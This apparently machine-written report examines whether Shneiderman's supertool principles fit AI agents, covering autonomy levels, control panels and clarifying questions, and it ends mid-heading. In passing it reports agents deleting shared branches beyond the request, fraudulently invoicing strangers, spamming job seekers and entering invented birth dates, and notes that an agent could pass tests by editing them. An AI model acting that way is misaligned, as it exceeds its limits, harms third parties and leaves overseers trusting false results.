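# Whether supertool design principles apply to general-purpose AI agents

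## Where supertool principles come from and what an AI agent is

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman uses the term "supertool" for a computer system that greatly extends what a person can do while the person stays in control and responsible. Shneiderman was the founding director of the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland. He worked out most of his design rules for supertools in the early 1980s, largely by looking at word processors, spreadsheets and video games, and he now applies them to AI that came later.

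An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text in reply) that runs in a loop with software tools and chooses each action based on the results of the last. Since late 2024, companies have sold agents that work for minutes or hours on open-ended tasks, such as repairing a program or booking a trip. The person who sets the task may pick none of the steps. Supertool principles were devised for clicking and dragging, and it isn't obvious that they still make sense for these agents. To find out, we need to know what the principles were for.

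### Direct manipulation

Direct manipulation is an interface style in which the user acts on visible objects in quick, small, reversible steps and sees each result at once. Shneiderman says he coined the term in 1982 to describe what successful programs were already doing. *Direct Manipulation*, his August 1983 article, describes how he talked to people who loved particular programs and asked what those programs had in common. He found that users could see what they were working on and change it in rapid, easily reversed steps, by pointing and moving instead of typing commands as older systems required.

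Suppose someone wants to move a letter from the desktop into a folder. Both appear on the screen as icons, so the person can see beforehand what can be moved and where. As the person drags the letter, its icon follows the pointer, and the folder lights up when the letter is over it to show that it will accept the drop. The file doesn't move until the person releases the mouse button, so they can still choose another folder. Afterwards the letter is visible in its new place, and the person can drag it back if that was the wrong one. Nielsen (2023), in *Direct Manipulation*, gives much the same example and puts the longest tolerable delay at a tenth of a second. The screen seems to lag behind the hand if the delay is longer.

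The properties depend on one another. Feedback lets the person notice a mistake, small steps keep the mistake small, and reversibility makes it easy to undo. An undo command, for example, is not much use to somebody who can't tell that anything went wrong.

Shneiderman's favourite example in 1983 was driving. A driver turns the wheel and watches the road swing round. With typed commands, the driver would have to enter LEFT 30 DEGREES and then a second command to find out where the car was. Shneiderman had limited evidence for preferring the first style. He cited one comparison in which full-page text editors took half the time of editors that showed a line at a time, and much of the rest came from enthusiasts' reports. The style also works less well when there are many objects to handle, which is when people start wanting to hand the job over. Nielsen points out that moving many objects by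 hand is laborious and that a screen can only show so many.

### Automation and control as separate dimensions

Engineers long thought of automation as a single scale. The best-known version, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels, from the human doing everything unaided to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the human. Each step up leaves the person with less control.

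Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejected that trade-off, which he admitted his own textbook had repeated. He drew automation and human control as two separate axes, so a system can be high or low on each. Airbags and pacemakers are highly automatic and appropriately leave the person almost no control, because there is no time for anyone to step in. Piano playing is all human control and hardly any automation, because people do it for its own sake. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he wants a great deal of both, which is the core of what he calls human-centered AI.

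His standard example is a phone camera. It sets the aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand, while the screen shows the picture the user would get by pressing the button now. The user frames the shot and decides when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of a friend, the user can correct it by tapping the friend's face on the screen.

Shneiderman recognizes that both automation and human control can be excessive. The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software that its designers left out of the manual and did not train pilots to override, and two crashes killed 346 people. Too much human control can also be deadly, which is why aircraft have interlocks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust before the wheels are on the ground. Shneiderman leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to future research, so whether a given product really offers high control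 is still open to argument.

Apart from the Bloomberg Terminal, a workstation for financial professionals, Shneiderman's examples of supertools do small jobs and leave the next step to the person. His slides, *Human-Centered AI* (2022), list the terminal along with spelling correction, digital camera controls, navigation choices, and autocompletion in texting and search. In the navigation example, the driver enters a start, a destination and a departure time, algorithms offer routes, and the driver picks the shorter one or the scenic one (Shneiderman, 2022, *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*). The Next Web (2022) adds sliders for choosing music and checkboxes for narrowing a shop's search results. His 2022 book contrasts supertools with agents, and one of its chapters is called "Intelligent Agents vs Supertools", according to the *Book Review* from the Human Factors and Ergonomics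 Society (HFES).

### The principles in Shneiderman's words

Shneiderman has published several lists of design principles, which vary in length and wording. The fullest for this report's purposes is the set of six "Prometheus Principles" in the 2020 paper: consistent interfaces in which users can form, express and revise what they want; continuous display of the objects and actions of interest; reversible actions; feedback; progress indicators; and completion reports. Four requirements from his writings apply most directly to software that acts by itself.

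The predictability principle comes from a phrase Shneiderman has used for decades. In 2020, he wrote that successful designs are "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable". In a 1997 debate, he said more precisely that systems work best when users have "a clear predictive model of what their actions will produce". By this standard, a person must be able to tell beforehand what will happen, so a good explanation afterwards isn't enough.

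The 2020 wording on reversal, "rapid, incremental, and reversible actions", is almost unchanged from 1983. The original reason was partly psychological, because people who can easily undo a step worry less about making mistakes or destroying a file.

The same list includes "informative feedback to acknowledge each user action". Stanford HAI's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an abstract for an October 2019 talk, has "informative feedback for every user action". Both versions refer to the user's actions. An agent takes most of the actions itself, and read literally, the principle does not cover those, though the progress indicators and completion reports on the 2020 list partly fill the gap.

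Of the four, direct control has the least settled wording. Shneiderman usually writes "controllable". In the 1997 paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, Shneiderman holds that users gain confidence because "they are the initiators of action". An essay by Shneiderman in the winter 2021 issue of *Issues in Science and Technology* puts the principle most bluntly: "Humans are in control; computers are predictable." Shneiderman's reason is that people are answerable for what their machines do, so they have to be able to anticipate it.

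A designer can add undo and feedback to a product as features, but predictability and control describe a person's relationship to the whole system, so no single feature can provide them.

### The 1997 debate with Pattie Maes

Shneiderman has argued against agents before. In early 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory twice, at a January conference on intelligent interfaces and at CHI 97 in Atlanta in March. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) prints excerpts in which Maes defines an agent as software that learns a user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the interests change. Most of her examples made recommendations. Letizia, for instance, followed the links on a web page to find other pages the user might like. Kasbah went further and haggled with other people's agents.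 A user could tell it to take up to two months to sell a CD, asking $12 and accepting no less than $9. Maes argued that people were overloaded and would have to delegate, because the web was too big and changeable to lay out on a screen, its new users had no training, and the number of tasks kept growing. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it. She was content to give up control over the details if the job came out well enough and saved her time.

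Shneiderman replied that people want to foresee what their software will do and to feel that they did the job themselves. He thought talk of intelligent agents blurs who is responsible when something fails. As an alternative he showed FilmFinder, which plots 1,500 films as coloured dots and redraws them within a tenth of a second as the user moves a slider. He conceded "half a point" by accepting that adaptive algorithms could run out of sight, as they do in a car engine, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and agreed that users must be able to bypass them.

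By the end of their debate, Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than its publicity suggested. Maes thought much of the disagreement came from their subject matter, since Shneiderman studied professionals with orderly data and she studied untrained people on a disorderly web. She also said she had deliberately chosen applications where an error, such as a wrong web page, does little harm. That part of her argument does not apply to software that can delete files. The debate has continued, though. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) calls it canonical, and in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2026) still argued his side through an exchange with the information scientist Chirag Shah and a proposal to add control panels to chatbots.

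### How an agent works today

A language model alone can only produce text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that offers it tools and carries out its tool calls, which are actions such as running a command, editing a file, or sending a message. The program sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs plain text, a tool call, or both. The program executes any tool call and adds the output to the record that the model receives next. This cycle repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

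The AI company Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code, and its developer guide follows one small job through the loop. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. (A test, here, is a short piece of code that checks whether other code behaves as it should.) In the guide, Anthropic has the agent make five tool calls:

1. It runs the tests. The output shows three failures.
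2. It opens auth.ts, the code under test.
3. It opens auth.test.ts, the file that holds the tests.
4. It edits auth.ts.
5. It runs the tests again, and all three pass.

The agent then writes a one-line message that the bug is fixed, and stops. A turn is this whole stretch of work, from the agent's starting to its next stop, whether it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. (Anthropic's guide uses the word differently, for each single pass round the loop.)

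The agent chose all five actions from the one sentence the user typed, and no programmer had scripted them. It picked each call based on the results so far, and would probably have tried another edit if the last run had failed. The product's manual, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, tells users they need not say which files to read or which commands to run. The model, Claude, normally also decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ends when Claude judges that it has finished or needs more context. The user can interrupt at any point by pressing Escape.

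With the letter and the folder, the person saw the result of every hand movement and decided what to do next. In the agent's loop, the results go back to the model, which decides the next step, and the person may not be watching. With five calls the difference hardly matters, because anyone can read them all. But a request to restructure a module and update its tests can chain dozens of calls, and Anthropic warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run long.

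### Agent products since 2024

Programmers had an AI supertool of the approved kind before they had agents. Autocompletion suggested the next few lines, and the programmer pressed the tab key, read the suggestion and kept it or threw it away. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published, describes the shift from that routine to coding agents that go off and complete tasks alone. The main releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, came within about a year:

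- October 2024: Anthropic released computer use in beta. The model reads screenshots, moves the cursor, clicks and types.
- January 2025: OpenAI released Operator, an agent that fills in forms and places orders in its own web browser.
- February 2025: Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview. It runs in the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands.
- May 2025: OpenAI released Codex, a coding agent that works on a copy of the user's project on OpenAI's servers.
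- July 2025: OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which joined Operator's browsing to longer research tasks.
- October 2025: OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent mode.

Coding agents, browser agents and other kinds of agent have since become harder to tell apart. As of November 2026, Anthropic's manual describes Claude Code as good for anything a person can do from the command line, including writing documents. It can also operate a browser, take requests through the messaging service Slack and pass parts of a job to other agents. In recent versions, sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start by default in auto mode, in which an automated check, rather than the user, approves or blocks most actions.

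Fall 2026 course notes at the University of Maryland, Shneiderman's own university, teach students to use Claude Code. Their headings use the vocabulary of direct manipulation, describing the permission setting as "a visible control" and Git, the standard program for storing successive versions of code, as "your undo button". In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe agents moving into daily deployment. They write that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. The failures they list when the agent's actions diverge from the goal include altered data, deleted files and misallocated resources.

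## Whether a system that chooses its own steps can be a supertool

In one sense of the word, every agent is already a supertool. In March 2026, Shneiderman wrote to Chirag Shah that people have agency, goals and intentions, while "any computing machine is just a tool (or a supertool)". Shneiderman thinks the word "agent" makes computers sound like people. Shah agreed that the machines are tools, but replied that the phrase "just a tool" may understate "the practical stakes". Shah thinks that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what users believe they know, reduce their wish to learn, and obscure who is accountable, because people deploy these systems as if they had agency. The two were discussing search engines and chatbots. The point about accountability also applies to an agent that repairs code, but the points about knowledge and learning may not.

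Shneiderman's sentence defines what kind of thing an agent is, but not whether anybody controls it. The flight-control software in the 737 MAX also ran on a computing machine, and Shneiderman treats it as a design failure. If his principles are to rule anything out, it must be possible for a product not to qualify as a supertool. A supertool must keep the person in control, which requires specifying what the person controls.

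### Five things a person can control

Take the agent that repaired auth.ts. The person who set it to work could have controlled any of five things:

- the aim, which was to get the failing tests to pass;
- the plan, such as whether to patch one function or rewrite the file;
- each action, meaning every tool call the agent makes;
- the limits, such as leaving the test file alone or spending no more than a set sum;
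- stopping, which means being able to halt the work before it finishes.

A user with step-level control decides or approves each action. Goal-level control lets the system choose the steps, while the user sets the aim and limits, can stop the work, and judges the result. Some users approve a plan and then let the agent carry it out, which gives them more than goal-level control but much less than step-level control.

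*Delegation Architectures* (Miller, 2005) proposed that operators control unmanned military vehicles as managers control other people's work, at the level of goals, because one operator could not steer many vehicles by hand. Miller listed five ways to instruct a subordinate: state a goal, give a plan, name things to avoid, name things to achieve on the way, or set a policy that ranks outcomes. In his prototype for planning missions with unmanned aircraft, an operator could pick "Airfield Denial", supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous, and let the software complete the plan. As few as five selections were enough, but the operator could also set details such as the altitude on take-off.

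Miller's software could fill the gaps safely because it and the operator worked from the same library of tasks, which specified, for example, that flying to the target begins with a take-off. Language-model agents share no such library with their operators, so they lack this safeguard when they fill gaps.

### The argument from separate axes

The case for calling agents supertools is based on Shneiderman's two-axis framework, in which automation and human control are independent. An agent adds automation, but on this view it need not reduce human control.

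The claim that automation and human control are independent means only that a good design can offer a lot of both, as the phone camera does. Adding automation can still reduce control. Shneiderman placed the self-driving cars of 2020 at high automation and inadequate human control. Whether an agent leaves people in control therefore depends on what sort of automation it adds.

A lift is another of Shneiderman's examples. A passenger presses a button, which lights up, and a display shows the lift approaching. Algorithms decide which of several lifts to send and where to park the idle ones. The passenger has no say in this and no reason to want any, because the designers set the lift's goals in advance. A camera is similar. It may focus on the wrong thing, but it won't choose a different person to photograph.

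An agent also chooses what to attempt. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required this of the 30 agents catalogued in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Each had to be able to break a high-level objective, such as "make money", into subgoals, and to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. The developer supplies the tools and the user supplies the aim, but nobody lists the subgoals in advance. The search researcher Ryen White, whose work Shneiderman discusses in the same March note, sees this as an advantage and argues that agents will spare users the work of dividing a task into parts.

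In the argument, "automation" therefore means both doing more of the work and making more of the decisions. A machine can take over a great deal of work without weakening anyone's control, but if an agent chooses how to fix a bug, the user hasn't made that choice. Agents add both kinds of automation, and the argument's conclusion follows only for the work.

Taking a decision away from the user may do no harm. Few photographers, for example, miss setting the aperture. Shneiderman's rule of thumb is that computers can take more control where a task is well understood and its setting is standardised, as in a lift shaft. But companies sell general-purpose agents largely for complex, poorly understood tasks, where he wants high human control as well as high automation.

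### Whether control over aims and limits is enough

A defender of agents can reply that people don't need to choose every step to be in control. Shneiderman's own examples support this reply, because in each one the person indicates what they want and the machine works within limits. People choose a setting on a dishwasher and leave the rest to sensors and timers, though they can still stop the machine to add a plate. A hospital patient with a pain-relief pump squeezes a trigger for another dose, and the pump withholds it if the last one was too recent, typically within six to ten minutes.

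*Human-controllable AI* (2025) also makes human-set boundaries the test of a well-designed system. It warns that high-speed trading algorithms can destabilise a market before any trader reacts, so the trader's authority over them has no practical effect. A stop button is useful only if the person can notice trouble and press it in time.

Critics of the reply can object that it abandons what direct manipulation meant. An agent with a goal takes the small steps itself and may present the user with one large result. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for human-AI collaboration, describes high control in Shneiderman's sense as "granular" and "immediate", and classifies a fully autonomous "auto-pilot" for writing as high automation with low control. That reading is supported by Shneiderman's text, which approvingly cites an Apple guideline that promises users "complete,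 fine-grained control over their work".

Shneiderman's slides also support this. He puts dishwashers and the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner under "active appliances", and the Mars rovers under "tele-bots". The machines that seem to be the best examples of goal-level control are therefore ones he does not classify as supertools.

The critics are right that goal-level control is not direct manipulation, and a company whose product offers only goal-level control should not claim the benefits of direct manipulation. But small reversible steps were useful because they let people foresee what would happen, catch and repair mistakes, and answer for the outcome. An agent could serve the same ends if its user can foresee roughly what it may do within the limits, see enough to notice when it goes wrong, stop it in time, and correct what it has done. That seems the fairest test of whether an agent applies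 the principles. An agent that offers only a text box and a stop button would fail it. The test fits Shneiderman's definition of a supertool, though not his list of examples.

### How much autonomy developers should build in

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can decide how much control to leave with the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user, and separates this from capability, since a very capable agent can still consult its user before every action. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, each named for the user's role. It illustrates them all with the same model, tools and request, which is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

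1. As an operator, the user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan, shares out the tasks, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback while the agent leads. The user can pause the work and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over.
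4. As an approver, the user sees the plan but isn't asked about it. The agent comes back only for things like passwords, obstacles it can't get past, and consequential actions that need a signature.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Step-level control belongs at the operator's end of this scale, goal-level control roughly corresponds to the consultant and approver roles, and the observer has very little control. Feng and colleagues think that agents whose users are only observers may be justifiable in a closed environment, such as a simulation, that limits what the agent can do.

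Feng and colleagues' framework helps the case for agents by showing that the same model can leave its user with a lot of control or hardly any. But it doesn't support the argument that autonomy and user involvement are separate axes. The framework separates autonomy from capability, but it defines autonomy by the user's absence, so more autonomy means less involvement. This is a single scale much like the one Shneiderman rejected.

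They also propose a way to measure autonomy, which Shneiderman had left to future research. Testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it misses the pass mark, they let a person give approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. A weak agent would need more help and so get a lower level even if its user had poor controls. The test may therefore measure an agent's need for help more than anyone's control over it.

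Staufer and colleagues applied the five levels to 30 products available at the end of 2025. They rated chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Agents for business workflows often ran at levels 3 to 5 once a customer had set them up. For four of the products, the researchers found no documented way to stop the agent.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for an upper limit on agent autonomy. They rank systems by how much the model decides. In a "multi-step agent", people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which of them to use, when and how. A "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code, so people no longer control which functions exist. Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks to people grow as users cede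 control. Their most concrete argument is about security. Developers who control which code an agent can reach can block it from, say, contacting third parties, but an agent that writes its own code can open security holes they did not foresee.

They found no clear benefit in full autonomy to weigh against this, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. They acknowledge that others hope fully autonomous systems would offset human error or help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They respond that people should keep some control even over an AI with general, human-like abilities. They base their argument on published literature and product marketing, and did not measure agents at different levels of autonomy. Their most vivid example, a false warning in 1980 of more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, involved an early-warning system rather than a language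 model.

It is also hard to tell which products Mitchell and colleagues would forbid. Claude Code routinely writes and runs new code, which would put it at the top of their autonomy scale. But in the text they define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent confined to one folder would not meet that definition. On the narrower reading, they insist that people keep control of the limits, which goal-level control already requires.

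### Four cases

The table sets out who controls what in two of Shneiderman's supertools and two uses of an agent.

| | Camera autofocus | Route navigation | Agent fixing one bug | Agent running a shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | User | Driver | User | Owner |
| Plan | Designers, in advance | Driver, from the routes on offer | Agent, unless the user asks to see a plan | Agent |
| Each action | Camera focuses; user can correct it and takes the picture | Driver | Agent, with the user's approval if prompts are on | Agent, with a few exceptions |
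| Limits | Designers | Driver | User and developer | Owner, so far as the owner thinks of them |
| Stopping | User | Driver | User | Owner |

Autofocus passes easily, since the user sees the camera's choice before taking the picture and needs only a second or so to correct it.

Navigation software is a more useful comparison because it chooses the driver's turns. Shneiderman still calls it a supertool, so choosing steps does not disqualify a system. The driver can look over the whole route before leaving and makes every turn by hand, so rejecting a bad instruction takes no effort. An agent that shows its plan first comes fairly close to this, but it can seldom show a complete plan because its later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

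A user can have either step-level or goal-level control over the bug fix. Staufer and colleagues found command-line agents that ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, and a user who reads those requests has step-level control. In auto mode the same user has goal-level control, which may be enough here because the aim is narrow and the tests check it. A programmer could guess most of the subgoals beforehand, but might not foresee that the agent could also make the tests pass by changing them. A limit on editing auth.test.ts would deal with that. Someone who can't read code is worse off because they have little besides the test results to judge by.

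Subgoals become hard to control when an agent runs a business. Andon Labs, a safety startup, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the agent then chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. In Stockholm, the company told another agent to run a profitable café and work out the operational details itself. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Fortune (2026) describes the premise of these businesses as "no human decision-makers".

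In practice, Andon Labs kept some decisions for people. It went back to step-level control for dismissal, the action with the gravest effect on a person. When a shop worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, the agent failed to apply an attendance policy it had written. Staff told the agent to look up the policy and reconsider. It then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab is also the workers' legal employer, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone.

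The owner's instructions can be even looser. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. One, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so much email that providers blocked it. It then switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Nobody had listed fraudulent billing as a subgoal, and the instruction did not exclude it.

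Andon Labs set firmer limits for 15 online businesses run by AI agents, which it launched on November 30, 2026. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that every one lost money over three days of trading. Faisal (2026) lists the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. They included a ban on unsolicited sales messages and requirements to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. The agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served. The agent running on Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which none of the rules that Faisal lists addressed. An owner in this position sets the agent's goal and can switch it off, but learns what the limits should have been by watching the agent cross them. By the test of foresight, such an agent isn't a supertool, even though it may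 run on the same model that fixes a bug acceptably.

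## Telling an agent what to do in words or through visible controls

Direct control starts with users telling an agent what they want, usually by typing a sentence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, a branch is a separate line of work on a project's code. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines, and a team shares remote branches on a server. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some with a pattern match and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

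### How much a sentence leaves open

The request has at least five reasonable readings:

| Reading | What the agent would delete |
|---|---|
| Local branches whose changes are already in the main code | Spare copies on the user's machine |
| Local branches with no remaining counterpart on the server | Copies on the user's machine, possibly the last ones |
| Remote branches that the team has finished reviewing | Shared copies, including work the team turned down |
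| Any branch that nobody has touched for three months | Anything dormant, including unfinished work |
| Branches that have fallen behind the main code | Nothing; the agent would bring them up to date |

Programmers who automate this job disagree about what it is, and either version described here would be a fair response to the sentence. *Automate Git Branch Hygiene with the /clean-up skill for Claude Code*, a developer's blog post, describes a command that covers the table's first two readings and then updates the remaining branches. The script in *Cleaning 750 Stale Branches Across 5 Repos* deletes remote branches whether the team merged the proposed change or closed it without merging.

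*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with requests like this. It used 69 maintenance tasks, including deleting stale branches, with 32 versions of each instruction. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. In the runs where an agent acted, it touched the wrong object or did more than the task required 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Vagueness about the object caused most of the wrong-target errors. Agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would be serious. Most of the instructions were vague on purpose, and the researchers had switched off confirmation, so these are not error rates for ordinary use.

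The damage also depends on what the user leaves out. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed different parts of the instructions for 48 tasks and recorded 20,160 runs. Agents completed 77.0% of runs with full instructions and 13.8% when the goal was missing. They completed 77.5% when the limits were missing, but every completed run broke a limit that appeared only in the full instructions. Missing limits are a serious problem for goal-level control because the user receives finished work and may see no sign that anything went wrong.

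### Shneiderman's control panels

A form for cleaning up branches might have checkboxes for local and remote, a menu for merged, closed or inactive, and a list of the branches that match. The user would see that remote branches were an option before the agent acted. The user also couldn't request anything the form didn't list, which would prevent some mistakes but also some legitimate requests.

In a keynote in March 2026, Shneiderman proposed combining words with forms. The user starts with a request in ordinary language, and compact control panels show further possibilities as buttons, menus, checkboxes and sliders. The user refines the request by rewording it or choosing from more panels. AI can set the defaults, adjust the panels to the context and recommend options. Shneiderman's main reason is that people recognise a choice in front of them more easily than they recall one.

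Shneiderman took his examples from sites for booking restaurants, flights and hotels, and from Amazon. He said ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about and so are unlikely to request. His mock-up puts some of the available goals, styles, tones and formats on the screen. He believes such an interface would lead more people to take on ambitious tasks, but he reports no test of it in his account of the keynote. Chirag Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that is measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window.

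Visible controls suit booking sites because their customers all want much the same thing. The designers of a restaurant site know in advance that a booking has a date, a time and a number of guests. Nobody could design a similar form for "fix the login bug", because the choices depend on what the agent finds in the code. The owner of an agent-run café would have the same problem, because the control panel would have to cover decisions that nobody has thought of yet.

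### Panels drawn by the model

The model itself could draw such a panel, since recent models can produce a working interface on request. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) had Google's models build a custom web page in answer to each prompt. Human raters preferred the page to an ordinary formatted text answer 82.8% of the time. They saw pages prepared in advance, so they didn't experience the wait, which was often a minute or two. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, also found that people preferred generated interfaces to chat, by up to 72%. Both studies tested interfaces for presenting answers, not for controlling an agent.

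*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Shneiderman's proposal. Its system turns phrases in the user's own prompt into controls. In a request for a funny blog post in three paragraphs, "funny" becomes a slider and "3 paragraphs" a counter. The system can also suggest preferences the user hasn't stated, and it highlights the parts of the text that each control affected. In a study, 12 participants matched a target style more precisely with the system than with prompts alone. The study used only writing tasks, where a bad setting means generating another draft.

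A panel generated for controlling an agent can offer only the options the model came up with. If the model overlooks the difference between local and remote branches, the panel will omit it, and the user may assume the list is complete. Generated panels may also change from one request to the next, whereas the first of Shneiderman's Prometheus Principles is to keep interfaces consistent. Leviathan and colleagues could keep colours and fonts the same across pages, but users also need to find the same control in the same place.

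People may not use the controls even when the right ones are available. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that users found some preferences hard to form and didn't act on others that they could put into words. It suggests leaving parts of an interface visibly unfinished to invite changes.

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) compared forms with delegation in *Delegating or Doing?*. They gave 73 students 16 small jobs on a website, such as creating a post or deleting a user. One group had ordinary forms, another was told to rely on a chat assistant as much as possible, and a third could choose between the two. The assistant reduced clicking and scrolling but saved no significant time. Students showed no clear reluctance to hand over deletions, though a wrong deletion on a site built for an experiment would have done them little harm. How much they delegated depended more on the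 person than on the task, which is a reason to offer both forms and an assistant.

### Mixed initiative and the return of the command line

In a mixed-initiative design, either the user or the system can take the lead. For example, the user might set a task, and the system might interrupt to propose a change. *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)* (Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu, 2025) argues that better algorithms alone won't fix language models' false statements, unpredictable output and opacity, and calls for interfaces that combine agents with direct manipulation. The paper is a proposal for a workshop and doesn't test this position.

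Many successful agents instead use the command line, the style of interface that direct manipulation was meant to replace. De Masi (2026), in *Terminal Is All You Need*, notes that Claude Code, Codex and the agent mode of the code editor Cursor all work through a stream of text, although competing companies built them and Cursor is otherwise graphical. He gives three reasons. Language models read and write text, so they can issue commands without interpreting a picture of a screen. Users can follow the work because the conversation, the record of actions and the requests for approval all appear in the same stream. And people can type ordinary language instead of memorising commands. De Masi also sees mixed initiative here, since the prompt shows when the agent has handed control back.

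The third reason addresses much of Shneiderman's 1983 complaint about command lines, but not his 2026 complaint about chatbots. Users no longer have to remember the exact command for deleting a remote branch, but they still have to remember that remote branches exist and that the agent might delete them, because a blank prompt doesn't show them either fact. Another, simpler explanation for the convergence is that the main customers for these products were programmers who already worked in terminals. De Masi draws mostly on software development and reports no experiment of his own, though he suggests one in which people oversee the same task through either a text stream or a replay of the screen.

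### Clarifying questions

An agent can also narrow a request by asking about it. Asking "Local only, or on the server too?" about the branches would have prevented the worst outcome.

The best evidence that questions help comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*. They adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client for as long as it liked, and then built the software without further help. The researchers ran two models with and without the questions:

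| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

These are the shares of jobs that passed every acceptance test. The gains are large, but the simulated client had the complete requirements and never got tired or changed its mind. Real clients often work out what they want along the way. Some of the original Upwork conversations revealed new requirements after the first request, and about 31% of those requirements came out after the first quarter of the exchange.

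Asking more questions doesn't reliably help. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that results often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions grew. Some questions, such as one about the internal state of a cache manager, were useless because users couldn't answer them. A small model the researchers trained to ask relevant, answerable questions did as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) tested asking questions first on 189 tasks that required turning a description into a formal specification. It raised the success rate by 6.3 points in the best combination of models and lowered it in others.

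How much information helps an agent also depends on when the agent gets it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues withheld one piece of information from each task and supplied it partway through (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, 2026). On one set of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as agents that had it from the start. By 70%, learning the goal no longer helped. Supplying a missing input, such as which data source to use, helped until about halfway. When the models could ask for themselves, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first asked at 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked, though newer models may do better.

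These four studies used simulated users or scripted answers. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) studied healthcare professionals querying a database in ordinary language. Their own queries triggered a clarifying question 24.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for detailed questions written in advance. Experiments with carefully written prompts may therefore understate how often agents need to ask for clarification. Participants strongly preferred the conversational version to one that answered in a single turn.

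An agent's questions help least when the user hasn't stated the limits on a task. Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if every agent that asked had received full information. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the request left out the goal, but only from zero to 3.2% when it left out the limits. Agents rarely asked about limits, probably because nothing in the request suggested that there were any. The researchers advise users to state at the start what the agent may do and which data it may access.

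### Editable plans

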